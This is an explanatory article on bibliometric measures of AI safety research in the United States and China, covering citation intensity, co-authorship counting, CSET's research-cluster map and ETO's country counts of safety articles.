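# Citation and co-authorship studies of AI safety research in the United States and China

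## How citations and joint papers measure the links between two countries' research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues something its makers never intended. Universities and companies in both the United States and China publish it, and the two governments treat each other as rivals in AI. Several teams have tried to find out whether researchers in the two countries use each other's work or proceed separately, by counting safety papers by country, mapping who writes with whom, and tallying who cites whom.

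Studies of the research links between countries use bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. They rely mainly on papers' references and author lists. There are counts of safety papers by country, and citation tables for AI as a whole and for science as a whole, but nobody seems to have published a country-to-country citation table for safety papers alone. A figure about "American and Chinese research" may therefore describe safety research, all of AI, or all of science. Safety papers and face recognition papers draw on partly different literatures, so a figure for all of AI may not hold for safety.

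### What a reference records

When one paper lists another in its bibliography, the entry is a reference for the first paper and a citation for the second. If a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai lists a paper from Berkeley, a citation database records one dated link from China to the United States. It records the same link whether the Fudan team rebuilt the Berkeley method in full or mentioned it briefly alongside seven others.

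*Status drives how we cite* (2020) reports a survey in which 9,380 authors from across the academic fields explained 17,154 citations and said that 54% had little or no influence on their work. Some of these were courtesy citations, added out of politeness, habit or caution. They go disproportionately to lightly cited papers, whereas authors tend to find heavily cited papers earlier in a project and read them more closely. A thousand references to famous papers therefore probably reflect more influence than a thousand references to obscure ones, and a plain count will understate dependence on whichever country produced the famous papers. In an experiment within the survey, the researchers showed citation counts to some respondents and hid them from others, and low counts lowered people's opinion of a paper's quality. A country whose papers start out little cited may therefore have trouble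 gaining citations for reasons unrelated to the papers themselves.

Reading the citing sentence does not reliably show why a paper was cited. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of research on citing behaviour, describes a study in which independent readers' judgements of why papers were cited matched the citing authors' own reasons only to a limited extent.

Citation counts also miss influence that leaves no reference. A company may test its model with a method from a foreign paper and publish nothing. A team may download a foreign dataset and forget to credit it, or link to a web page that no citation database covers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns in the *Documentation* for its Research Almanac that military and commercial research may never appear in open sources, and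 that it cannot know how much of this hidden work exists. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US federal agency that tracks research output, excludes working papers from its 2026 indicators, according to their *Technical Appendix*, but much AI safety work circulates as preprints for months or permanently.

Language coverage probably also biases these measures. ETO's Almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract, as does Scopus, the commercial database behind the NCSES figures. NCSES also notes that researchers tend to prefer citing literature in their native language. If that holds for Chinese AI researchers, the missing Chinese-language papers cite Chinese work more heavily than the included papers do, so China's literature appears to cite foreign work more heavily than it does.

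### Joint papers, and how a paper gets a country

A joint paper has at least one author at an American institution and at least one at a Chinese institution. ETO's *Documentation* for its Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics, a dataset that includes AI safety among its fields, gives examples of how joint papers are counted. A paper from New York University, Oxford and Peking University counts once for each of the three country pairs. A paper from New York University, Harvard and Oxford counts once for the United States and Britain, because the second American university does not add to the count. ETO drops any pair of countries with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year, since errors in the underlying data could badly distort counts that small.

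Joint papers are better evidence of contact than citations are, because co-authors have usually at least exchanged drafts. But a joint paper doesn't show which side supplied the idea, so on its own it is weak evidence of which country depends on the other's research.

Studies assign papers to countries by the institutions that authors list on them, not by the authors' nationality. In ETO's example, Professor Jane Smith's papers count for the United States while she is at the University of Texas, and her new papers count for Japan once she moves to the University of Tokyo. By the same rule, papers by a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford count as American. If she writes one with her former supervisor in Beijing, it counts as a joint US–China paper, though it could also be seen as two members of one Chinese lab continuing to work together. NCSES adds that some affiliations are honorary or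 out of date.

Studies follow different conventions for assigning a paper to countries when its authors work in more than one. A hypothetical paper might list Zhao and Lin of Peking University, Sun of Fudan University, Baker of the University of Texas and Hughes of Oxford, in that order.

| Counting rule | China | US | UK | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
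| Fractional, by country | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| First author only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Whole counting counts a paper from three countries three times, once for each country, so national shares can add up to more than 100%. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports that most studies comparing the methods prefer fractional counting, but it also gives the case for keeping both, because whole counting measures participation and fractional counting measures contribution. NCSES uses fractional counting for national output and whole counting for collaboration, and cautions that the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. ETO uses whole counting.

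The choice between whole and fractional counting can change the US–China comparison. *A discussion of measuring the top-1 percent most-highly cited publications* (2022) found that fractional counting lowered both countries' shares of the most cited papers, and lowered the American share more. But its fractional counts cover 2010–2016 and its whole counts cover 2015–2019, so some of the difference between them may be due to change over time.

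Other teams sort papers into groups. In *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) define seven groups, including papers by authors in China alone, papers with a Chinese author and no American, and papers with authors from both countries and no others. On a strict reading, the five-author paper above fits none of the seven because one of its authors is British.

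Whole counting, which credits a paper in full to every country among its authors, also affects citation counts. Suppose a paper with Chinese, American and British authors cites a paper from MIT. Under whole counting, that reference is a Chinese, an American and a British citation of American work. *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (2023) uses a similarly broad definition, counting a country self-citation whenever the citing and cited papers both have an author from that country. A rise in joint papers can therefore increase the measured number of Chinese citations of American work even if all-Chinese teams cite as they did before.

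### Reference share, citation intensity and asymmetry

The simplest measure of a citation flow is the reference share:

s(i → j) = references from country i's papers to country j's papers ÷ all references from country i's papers

Databases cannot place every cited paper in a country, so the denominator of a citation share needs care. In *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, Deng, Ma and Liu (2026) count only references whose country they can identify. This is sensible as long as the references they leave out are not mostly from one place.

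A reference share depends heavily on size. Everyone cites American papers a lot partly because there are a lot of American papers. Citation intensity corrects for that:

R(i → j) = s(i → j) ÷ country j's share of all papers available to cite

An intensity of 1 means that authors in country i cite country j exactly in proportion to its output. Above 1 they over-cite it, and below 1 they under-cite it. To put the two directions into a single number, take the difference of the intensities and divide by their sum:

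A = [R(China → US) − R(US → China)] ÷ [R(China → US) + R(US → China)]

This asymmetry index runs from −1 to +1. It is 0 when the two countries cite each other with equal intensity, and it approaches +1 as the citations between them come entirely from Chinese papers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that American authors write 40% of the papers available to cite and Chinese authors write 10%. Chinese papers send 44% of their references to American papers, and American papers send 4% of theirs to Chinese papers, a ratio of 11 to 1. Dividing each share by the cited country's share of available papers gives intensities of 44 ÷ 40 = 1.1 and 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4, a ratio of 2.75 to 1. A, the difference between the intensities divided by their sum, is 0.7 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.47. Chinese papers still cite American work more intensively than the reverse, but most of the 11 to 1 ratio arises because there are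 four times as many American papers to cite.

The second row below shows the result if American authors double the share of their references that goes to China, from 4% to 8%, and the share that goes to third countries falls by the same 4 percentage points.

| Invented case | China's share of papers | China → US references | US → China references | R(China → US) | R(US → China) | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
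| Starting point | 10% | 44% | 4% | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| Americans cite China more | 10% | 44% | 8% | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| China writes more papers | 20% | 44% | 4% | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.69 |

In the second row, the relation has become much more mutual, but American work still receives the largest share of both countries' references, 70% of the American ones and 44% of the Chinese ones. The same data can fit both the claim that Chinese researchers cite mostly American work and the claim that the dependence is becoming more mutual.

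In the third row, China's share of the papers has doubled at the expense of third countries, while the reference shares have not changed. The index has jumped to 0.69 even though no author has changed citation habits. One could fairly read the rise as American neglect of a growing literature, or as a lag, since new papers take time to be read and cited. The index cannot separate the two explanations, and this ambiguity will persist for a country whose output is growing fast.

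A is 0 whether both intensities are 1 or both are 0.1, so a fall in A could mean either that the two countries' research has become more closely linked or that each country's papers now cite the other's equally rarely. A also depends on which papers the analyst counts as "available to cite". Safety papers frequently cite general machine-learning papers, so dividing all their references by each country's share of safety papers alone would include the general papers in the numerator but not in the denominator.

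NCSES calls this measure the relative citation index. *Relative citation index for 15 largest producing regions, countries, or economies* (NCSES, 2023) covers all of science and engineering and counts papers fractionally. For 2020, it gives an intensity of 0.74 for China citing the United States and 0.48 for the United States citing China, so A is about 0.21. Both countries under-cited each other, and both over-cited themselves, a tendency known as home bias.

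### What chance would produce

Intensity corrects for how many papers a country writes, but not for how often the world cites them. In the invented example, American papers make up 40% of the total and receive 44% of Chinese authors' references, an intensity of 1.1. If American papers attract 50% of all references worldwide, Chinese authors cite them less than the world as a whole does, even though the intensity is above 1.

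The second yardstick is roughly what a null model provides. A null model is a copy of the real network that keeps certain totals fixed and randomises the rest, so any pattern that remains results from those totals alone. Deng and colleagues built one from about 45 million papers in Web of Science, a large citation database, by in effect swapping references between papers. Suppose papers A and B both date from 2020, A cites X, B cites Y, and both X and Y date from 2015. After the swap, A cites Y and B cites X. Every paper keeps the same number of references and citations, and the years still match, but any preference for a particular country is gone. Deng and colleagues repeated the shuffle ten times and divided each country's real rate of citing its own papers by the average shuffled rate.

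The correction matters most for a country whose output is growing fast. If a country writes 5% of the world's papers and its researchers pick references at random, about 5% of those references will be to the country's own papers. Once it writes 25% of the papers, the figure rises to about 25%. Growth alone would therefore explain part of the rise in China's self-citation rate. The model does not control for field, as its authors point out. When a country leads a research area, much of the best work to cite is its own, so some of the self-citation above chance will be justified.

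Null models can also be applied to whole countries. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) show in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* why raw counts can mislead. In 2021 Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France, about 5% of its collaborations, and Tunisia wrote 52 with France, almost 15% of its collaborations. Tunisia may well have the closer tie to France despite the smaller count. For each year, the researchers generated 500 random networks in which every country keeps, on average, its number of partners and its total collaborations or citations. They then expressed each real link as a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the random average, and treated scores above 2 as significantly strong.

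A z-score measures how unlikely a gap is to arise by chance, not how large the gap is, so a shortfall of a few per cent between two very large producers of research can yield a high z-score. Gallo and colleagues add together the citations in both directions between two countries and call the sum knowledge exchange. This total suits a study of whether research links between countries are weakening, but it cannot show which country depends more on the other. That requires separate counts for each direction, as in the NCSES table.

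### One Chinese word for safety and security

All these measures depend on first deciding which papers are about AI safety, and the category is wider in Chinese. The word ānquán (安全) means both "safety" and "security", as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) notes. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, defines safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and security as protection of the systems themselves against attack. The Chinese phrase for AI safety, 人工智能安全, covers both, so it also includes data protection, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the physical guarding of facilities. Concordia AI leaves those subjects out and writes "AI safety/security" where a Chinese text is ambiguous.

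*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) complains that technical and policy writers also use the two English terms interchangeably, and cites the International AI Safety Report, which counts the prevention of malicious use as safety. English-speaking authors can at least specify which they mean in a title, but Chinese authors who write ānquán, which can mean either, have to specify it later in the text, which a keyword search may not cover.

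A search on the Chinese phrase returns security papers that an English search for "AI safety" misses, which enlarges the denominator in the measures above. Suppose this raises China's share of citable papers from 10% to 15% in the invented example, while American safety authors, who have little reason to read about data protection, still give 4% of their references to Chinese papers. The intensity of American citation then drops from 0.4 to about 0.27 because the translated search term covers more papers.

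Some topics concern both safety and security in any language. Jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's restrictions, are a security matter because they attack a system, but they also produce the harmful output that safety researchers worry about. Concordia AI includes robustness to adversarial attack in its scope, and ETO uses a statistical classifier and calls the resulting counts estimates.

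## CSET's 2022 map of robustness, interpretability and reward learning research

A search for the phrase "AI safety" misses papers that study safety problems under other names. Researchers can instead group papers by their citations and then look for the groups that deal with safety. Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya made an early attempt at this in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which runs ETO. They found eight groups with 15,197 papers in all, and compared how much the United States, China and other regions had published in them. Their results are now dated because the trends they describe end in about 2020, before ChatGPT and nearly all research on the safety of large language models.

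### How the Map of Science groups papers

CSET's Map of Science treats every paper as a point and every citation as a link between two points. An algorithm then divides the network into research clusters, groups whose papers cite one another a lot compared with how often they cite, or receive citations from, papers elsewhere. Modularity measures how well a division does this. In its standard form, for a network with m links, it is:

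Q = sum over all clusters of [ links inside the cluster ÷ m − (link ends in the cluster ÷ 2m)² ]

Every link has two ends, so a link between two papers in the same cluster adds two ends to that cluster. The fraction on the left is the share of all links that fall inside the cluster. The squared term is roughly the share expected there in a null model that keeps each paper's number of links.

Suppose six papers form two trios. Each paper links to the other two in its trio, and one more link joins the trios, for a total of seven links. If each trio is its own cluster, each cluster has three inside links and seven link ends, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²), or about 0.36. If all six papers form one cluster, Q = 1 − 1 = 0. The algorithm keeps the trios separate because that gives the higher Q.

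Hundreds of millions of papers can be divided in too many ways for a computer to check them all. In its current documentation, ETO describes using the Leiden algorithm, which tries many random divisions and keeps the one with the highest modularity. Different runs can put the same paper in different clusters, so ETO ran the algorithm five times, discarded links between papers that shared a cluster in fewer than three runs, and clustered again using the remaining links. It then broke up clusters of fewer than 50 papers and moved their papers to the clusters most strongly connected to them. ETO adds later papers to the cluster they cite most.

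The clusters tend to match topics, because people who study attacks on image classifiers cite earlier work on those attacks. But the algorithm doesn't identify which topics concern safety, so Toner and Acharya had to do that themselves.

### From three documents to eight clusters

They started from three overviews of AI safety: a 2018 blog post from DeepMind, a list of research topics for a fellowship that the funder Open Philanthropy offered, and a 2018 literature review on the safety of artificial general intelligence. From these they took three areas to search for:

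- Robustness research tries to keep AI systems from failing in unfamiliar conditions or under deliberate attack.
- Interpretability research tries to make the inner workings of trained models understandable to people.
- Reward learning research has a system learn what its goal should be, often from human behaviour or feedback, instead of having a programmer specify the goal directly.

CSET drew up search terms for each area, such as "adversarial example", "explainab*" (which matches "explainable" and "explainability") and "inverse reinforcement learning". It left out "distributional shift", a core robustness problem, because the phrase appears in papers throughout machine learning.

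The search produced 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of its terms and at least half were AI papers. Toner and Acharya read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and dropped the clusters on other subjects, such as spelling correction and electronic health records, which left 13. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers from each remaining cluster and kept the eight in which at least 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

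| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated relevant share, by cluster | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% | Behind the US, growing fast |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% | Far behind the US |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% | Third, after the US and the EU |

The relevance estimates are rough. Each has a margin of about ten percentage points, and the brief gives two figures for one reward learning cluster, 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix. Multiplying each cluster's size by its estimated relevance suggests that between 12,400 and 12,700 of the 15,197 papers concern safety. The eight clusters also miss safety papers in clusters on other topics. For example, a reward learning paper that uses deep reinforcement learning might well be in a general reinforcement learning cluster.

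All three overviews came from outside China, so the search relied on Western organisations' descriptions of safety research. The brief couldn't show whether Chinese researchers think of these areas, and of AI safety in general, in similar terms, a question Acharya (2022) raised in a summary of the brief under the same title.

### Where Chinese researchers were active

Toner and Acharya charted papers per year by country and region, but their text gives no percentages for the American and Chinese shares. The two countries can therefore be compared only by rank and the approximate gap between them.

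China was strongest in robustness. The three clusters contained almost no papers before 2014, then grew slowly from about 2015 and much faster from around 2017. American and Chinese output both rose rapidly between 2018 and 2020, though American papers clearly outnumbered Chinese ones. Most of this work concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail, such as a stop sign with a few stickers that a vision system mistakes for a speed limit sign. One cluster of 4,406 papers, 29% of the whole collection, was almost entirely about them. China's strength in "safety" was therefore largely in adversarial examples, which researchers can study for security reasons or simply as a hard problem in computer vision.

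The two most cited papers in the robustness clusters introduced the problem of adversarial examples. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014) showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier label a school bus as an ostrich. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015) proposed an explanation and had more than 6,000 citations by the time of the brief.

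Interpretability research also grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s, but Chinese researchers had not taken it up as energetically. The European Union was a close second to the United States. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 data protection law may have helped by raising the prospect of a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, a plausible explanation that they didn't test. The most cited paper by far was *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), which introduced a way to see what the inner layers of an image-recognition network respond to.

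In reward learning, Chinese output grew significantly between 2015 and 2019, while European output grew relatively little in the latest years. Of the three areas, reward learning fits the safety label least well. Much of the work was on robots that copy human demonstrations, and it often aimed to make robots respond better to individual users. The three most cited works are a 2009 survey of robot learning from demonstration and papers from 2000 and 2004 on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers the goal behind observed behaviour.

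Toner and Acharya also found a cluster of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI, which did not meet their test because fewer than half its papers were AI papers. It contained *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which framed worries about advanced AI as technical problems for machine-learning researchers. Most of the literature that discussed AI safety by name was therefore in a different cluster from the adversarial examples research where China was strong, and a Chinese team's paper could count as robustness research even if the team had read no work described as AI safety.

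### What shared clusters reveal about dependence

Chinese and American robustness research appear in the same clusters, and all six papers the brief singles out as foundational in its three areas have authors at American institutions, including Google, New York University, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Berkeley. But the clusters alone don't show that Chinese robustness research builds on American research.

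A cluster's national shares and the value of Q don't show which country's research depends on the other's. In a hypothetical cluster of 100 American and 60 Chinese papers, every Chinese paper might cite five of the American papers while no American paper cites a Chinese one, so the Chinese research depends on the American. If the same 300 links ran the other way, the American research would depend on the Chinese, but the national shares and Q would be the same, because the formula for Q ignores the direction of links. It is also possible that neither group cites the other, and so neither depends on the other, but both cite the same twenty Canadian papers, which may be enough to hold the cluster together.

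Chinese output in robustness took off several years after the founding American papers appeared, so any citations between those papers and the later Chinese ones must be Chinese papers citing American ones. The dates are evidence about where the field began, but they don't show whether American papers from 2020 cited Chinese papers from 2018.

Toner and Acharya came closest to testing dependence with an informal check. They translated their search terms into Chinese and looked for further clusters with a high proportion of papers containing those terms, but found none. They took this to mean that Chinese researchers either published in English or, when they published in Chinese, cited enough English-language research to end up in the same clusters. A large Chinese-language safety literature whose papers mostly cited each other should have formed its own cluster, so the result counts against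 the idea of two isolated literatures.

There are two problems with reading more into it. English-language research is not the same as American research, since Chinese authors write a good deal of it. And Chinese work may have been too scattered, or may have used other words than direct translations of the English terms, to reach 5% of any cluster. (Toner and Acharya don't claim that the check was more than informal.)

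ETO's current cluster data would not show how often American and Chinese papers cite each other either. For each cluster, ETO records the percentage of papers with American authors and with Chinese authors, the number of joint papers for each pair of countries, and the other clusters that cite it or that it cites most. These fields could show that a mostly Chinese cluster cites a mostly American one. But for mixed clusters, the interesting case in robustness, the listed fields don't include a count of citations from one country's papers to the other's.

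### The map since 2022

Researchers can't simply rerun the 2022 analysis and compare results, because the map has changed. CSET had already rebuilt it before the brief came out, and Toner and Acharya could only list the closest match for each of their clusters. *Big changes to the Map of Science*, from ETO, describes a bigger change in December 2025, when clusters that had depended on citations alone began to depend also on how similar the papers' titles and abstracts are. The new clusters don't correspond one-to-one to the old. They should be more coherent by topic, but they are worse evidence of contact between researchers, because two papers with similar wording can now share a cluster even if no chain of citations connects them.

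The 2022 data included China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large database of Chinese publications. But the current map leaves out papers that appear only in China-based journals, and ETO advises caution with any conclusion about Chinese organisations.

The choice of search terms also matters. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a later CSET search of the older map by Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco, who took their terms from a US government framework for managing AI risk. They found 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the articles matched, and these clusters contained 29,858 articles over five years. Privacy and fairness appeared alongside robustness and explainability. According to ETO's *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2*, the United States and China led overall, and at least one European country was among the top three producers in 13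 of the 18 clusters.

One lead on how Chinese papers are currently distributed across safety topics is a reader's comment on a Substack newsletter. The reader filtered the map for clusters in which at least 30% of papers concern AI safety. Only eight of these clusters had Chinese authors on 10% or more of their papers, while eleven had a smaller share. Of the eight, three were about adversarial robustness and backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training), one was about explainability and one was about safe reinforcement learning. The eleven included clusters on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations.

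This is one person's query, and ETO's publications confirm only small parts of it. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* lists "Security and Safety of Language Models" among the fastest-growing clusters on the map. That cluster has the same number as the reader's prompt injection cluster. ETO also applied the 10% filter to eight large, fast-growing clusters on AI and cybersecurity, and three remained. Two of the three were about federated learning, which trains a shared model without pooling the data.

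Even if the query is accurate, a cluster below the 10% threshold can still include papers with Chinese authors. Chinese authors appear on about 12% of the English-language AI safety articles in ETO's *AI safety* count for 2019–2024, so a cluster at 9% would be only slightly below their average. Papers without affiliation data also lower every country's share if ETO counts them in the total, as its definition seems to imply. Concordia AI's breakdown of Chinese safety papers by research direction is a better guide to whether Chinese researchers neglect a topic.

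At least one independent check suggests that China has moved from second place to first in robustness research. ETO's *adversarial machine learning* page, which covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, counts 8,984 articles from China (27% of the total) and 6,064 from the United States (18%). Chinese output more than doubled over those years, while American output fell by 9%. Chinese authors appear on 32% of the top-cited articles and American authors on 26%. ETO sorts articles by topic label rather than by cluster, so its figures don't continue the 2022 chart, but the gap is large enough that the difference in method probably doesn't explain all of it.

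American articles on the topic still receive more citations each, an average of 43.3 against 25.9 for Chinese articles. That amounts to roughly 263,000 citations to American articles and 233,000 to Chinese ones, with joint papers counted in both totals. Chinese authors may have made many of the citations to American work, which would suggest that Chinese research depends on it more than if American authors were mostly citing each other.

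## Georgetown's counts of AI safety articles by country

By the count of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), China now leads the United States in adversarial machine learning but is second in AI safety as a whole. For 2019 to 2024, ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with American authors and 6,772 with Chinese authors. It counts more Chinese articles, 8,984, on adversarial machine learning alone, even though its definition of safety includes attacks on AI systems. ETO assigns the two labels separately, and the safety label depends on a definition that ETO had to write itself.

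### What ETO counts as safety research

No journal or repository category identifies AI safety research, so the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) wrote a definition with CSET's analysts and revised it several times as staff tested it on real articles. An article counts if its main subject is making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. If a developer's intentions are unstated, ETO assumes the intentions a reasonable outsider would. For example, research on preventing self-driving cars from killing people counts because a reasonable outsider would assume that developers don't intend those deaths.

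The definition covers robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, and the control of AI systems. It also covers biased training data, tests of deployed systems, user training, and AI that coordinates well with people. It leaves out most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, the use of AI to detect break-ins to computer networks, philosophical arguments about what fairness is, research agendas, and bibliometric studies such as ETO's own. It therefore excludes much of what the Chinese word ānquán covers, including most privacy research.

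ETO also considers an article less likely to qualify if it relies on benchmark gains to show its value. This could exclude many papers on adversarial attacks, which often report an attack's success rate on a standard dataset, and might explain part of the gap between China's two counts. The gap may also exist because the label for adversarial machine learning is looser.

### How staff labels trained the classifier

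There were too many AI articles to read, so ETO trained a classifier on 2,806 articles that its staff had marked as safety research or not after reading the titles and abstracts. Other CSET researchers, using the same written definition, independently marked 256 of these articles and agreed with the first reader on 75% of them.

The team then wrote 83 simple rules for guessing whether an article is about safety. Most look for particular words in the title or abstract, or check the venue or year. The team combined the results to provisionally label thousands more articles, a technique called weak supervision. ETO trained a statistical model on these labels and ran it on the English-language AI articles in its corpus.

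ETO tested the classifier against human labels. ETO's staff judged that 73.1% of the articles it tagged as safety research were tagged correctly (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the safety articles in the test (its recall). These errors largely cancel in a total, since 100 tagged articles correspond to about 92 real ones, but they may not cancel for each country. If Chinese teams describe their safety work in words that the rules don't cover, the classifier will miss more of it. ETO's documentation gives no accuracy figures by country.

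The test articles also differed from AI research in general. ETO gives a combined accuracy score (F1) of 76.3% for safety articles and an average of 82.5% across safety and non-safety articles. Calculated from these scores, the share of safety research among the test articles was about 31%, but the classifier tags only about 3% of all AI articles as safety. It wrongly tagged about 13% of the non-safety articles in the test. At that rate it would tag more than an eighth of all AI research as safety, so ordinary AI articles must be easier for it to reject. The precision of the published counts could therefore be higher or lower than 73%.

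### What the corpus leaves out

ETO's corpus combines several databases and holds over 280 million articles, but ETO has lost access to many China-based journals. That loss and the Almanac's English-only rule both lower the Chinese count by an unknown amount.

Companies in both countries keep research private, but this probably affects the American count more. Semafor, a news outlet that saw ETO's figures before their release in 2024, noted that OpenAI did not appear as a major contributor, though its chief executive was describing safety as a growing part of the company's work.

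About 21% of all articles in the corpus have no author data, and 28% of its distinct organisations have no country attached, so some papers can't be assigned to a country. ETO warns that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete, because its sources take time to add new papers and their details. This may affect safety research more than other fields, since safety research moves quickly and often appears first as preprints.

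### The three editions

The Emerging Technology Observatory published its first detailed account, *The state of global AI safety research*, in 2024 and a follow-up, *Still a drop in the bucket*, in 2025. Its newest figures are on the *Research Almanac*, a dashboard it last updated in August 2026. Each of the three covers six years and uses whole counting.

| | 2024 post | 2025 post | Newest page |
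|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 (implied by the shares) |
| American share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Chinese share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| European share | 19% | 18% | not given as a total |
| American share of top-cited | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Chinese share of top-cited | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| European share of top-cited | 15% | 17% | not given as a total |
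| American articles per Chinese article | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| The same, top-cited only | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The American share of top-cited articles appears to have nearly halved between the two posts, while China's overall share has not changed. The number of American top-cited articles still rose, from roughly 1,740 to 1,980, assuming that top-cited articles are a tenth of each total.

### Testing the American fall from 58% to 44%

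In the 2025 post, ETO says that American authors dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to European ones among the top-cited articles and that the difference may not be meaningful. This seems inconsistent with the published figures, which show the American lead over Europe shrinking from 43 points to 27. The wording may be imprecise, or ETO may have compared the new figures with a recalculated version of the old ones, in which case much of the fall would come from revised data.

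A country's share can also fall because the total has grown. Neither post says whether the total includes articles with no recorded country. According to the Almanac's documentation, such articles count towards a field's overall output but "may not be counted" in the country sections. This could mean that ETO excludes them from the total used to calculate shares, or only that it doesn't count them towards any country.

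ETO almost certainly calculates national shares from a total that includes many articles with no known country, which lowers every country's share. On its newest page, the top ten countries have 31,796 safety articles between them, counting joint papers more than once, out of about 56,000. If all 56,000 had a known country, at least 24,000 would have to come from countries outside the top ten. None of those countries can have more articles than Japan, which is tenth with 931, so there would have to be at least 26 of them even if each matched Japan, which seems very unlikely.

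A similar check, using AI as a whole, suggests that the first edition's percentages are also shares of all articles, including those with no known country. Semafor reported that American authors published 172,621 AI articles from 2017 to 2021. *The state of global AI research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), gives them 18% of about 1.2 million articles from 2017 to 2022. If the 18% is of the full 1.2 million, the American total is 216,000, leaving a plausible 43,000 or so for 2022. If ETO had first removed, say, a fifth of the articles for lack of a country, the total would be about 173,000, leaving almost none for 2022.

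The rule for the denominator probably did not change, but the mix of articles in it probably did. The American, Chinese and European shares of top-cited articles add up to 93% in the 2024 post and 79% in the 2025 post. The drop could come from a larger share of articles from other countries or with no recorded country, fewer joint papers between the three, or a combination of these. As a percentage of the three shares combined, the American share fell from 62% to 56%, which is about half of the apparent fall.

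Missing affiliations would also explain why the fall was so sudden. The two posts share five of their six years. From the first to the second, the total grew by about 15,000 articles, but the American count grew by only about 1,500. Allowing for the 2017 articles that dropped out, these figures would mean that roughly one in seven articles from 2023 had an American author, compared with two in five over the previous six years. American research did not shrink that much in one year. More likely, ETO received many of the 2023 articles before their affiliations, or its sources added articles to the earlier years too.

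The ratio of American to Chinese articles does not depend on the total used to calculate each country's share. Among top-cited articles, it fell from 2.9 to 2.4 between the posts, so the American lead over China seems to have narrowed, but by less than the drop in the American share from 58% to 44% suggests. The ratio could still be misleading if affiliations are missing more often for one country's papers than for the other's.

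Comparing either post with the newest page is harder because the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) overhauled its corpus in 2025. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, the overhaul removed Web of Science, and with it about 7% of the publications, fairly evenly across regions and fields. ETO also replaced its method of matching authors to institutions, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations but lowered some counts by correcting errors. The American safety count fell from roughly 13,500 in the 2025 post to 11,829 on the newest page, even though the window had moved forward to a year of higher American output, so at least part of the drop must come from the revision.

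Growth rates within the newest page are better evidence of a real shift, because ETO processed all six years in the same way. American output rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024, and Chinese output by 365%. Every other country in the top ten also grew faster than the United States, from France at 109% to India at 1,481%. If each country's output grew at a steady yearly rate, American authors wrote about 2,500 safety articles in 2024 and Chinese authors about 2,100. By this rough estimate, the two countries were close in yearly output by 2024, although the United States was well ahead over the full six years.

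### How much of each country's AI research is about safety

Chinese researchers publish far more AI research than American researchers but rank second in safety research, because safety makes up a smaller share of their work. Semafor reported that safety accounted for 5% of American AI research and 1% of Chinese AI research from 2017 to 2021. For 2019 to 2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory counts 261,681 AI articles with American authors and 459,932 with Chinese authors. Dividing the safety counts by these totals gives 4.5% for the United States and 1.5% for China.

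The new figures round to the old ones, so they don't show a change by themselves. But Chinese AI safety output grew by 365% from 2019 to 2024 while Chinese AI output as a whole grew by 119%, so safety's share of Chinese AI research roughly doubled. Safety's share of American AI research rose by about a quarter.

The American share of top-cited articles has also fallen in AI as a whole, from 36% in ETO's 2024 figures to 24% on the newest page, while the Chinese share rose from 31% to 33%. China now has more highly cited AI articles than the United States, but little more than half as many highly cited safety articles. The 2025 overhaul affects this comparison too.

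### Tsinghua, Carnegie Mellon and citations per article

In the 2025 post, Tsinghua University in Beijing ranked fifth among the organisations producing safety articles, and the other nine in the top ten were American. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford led. On the newest page, ETO ranks Carnegie Mellon first with 646 articles, Tsinghua second with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences third with 494. Google appears to have dropped to seventh. The new method of matching authors to institutions may have caused some of these changes, since ETO doesn't group a company's subsidiaries and divisions under one name.

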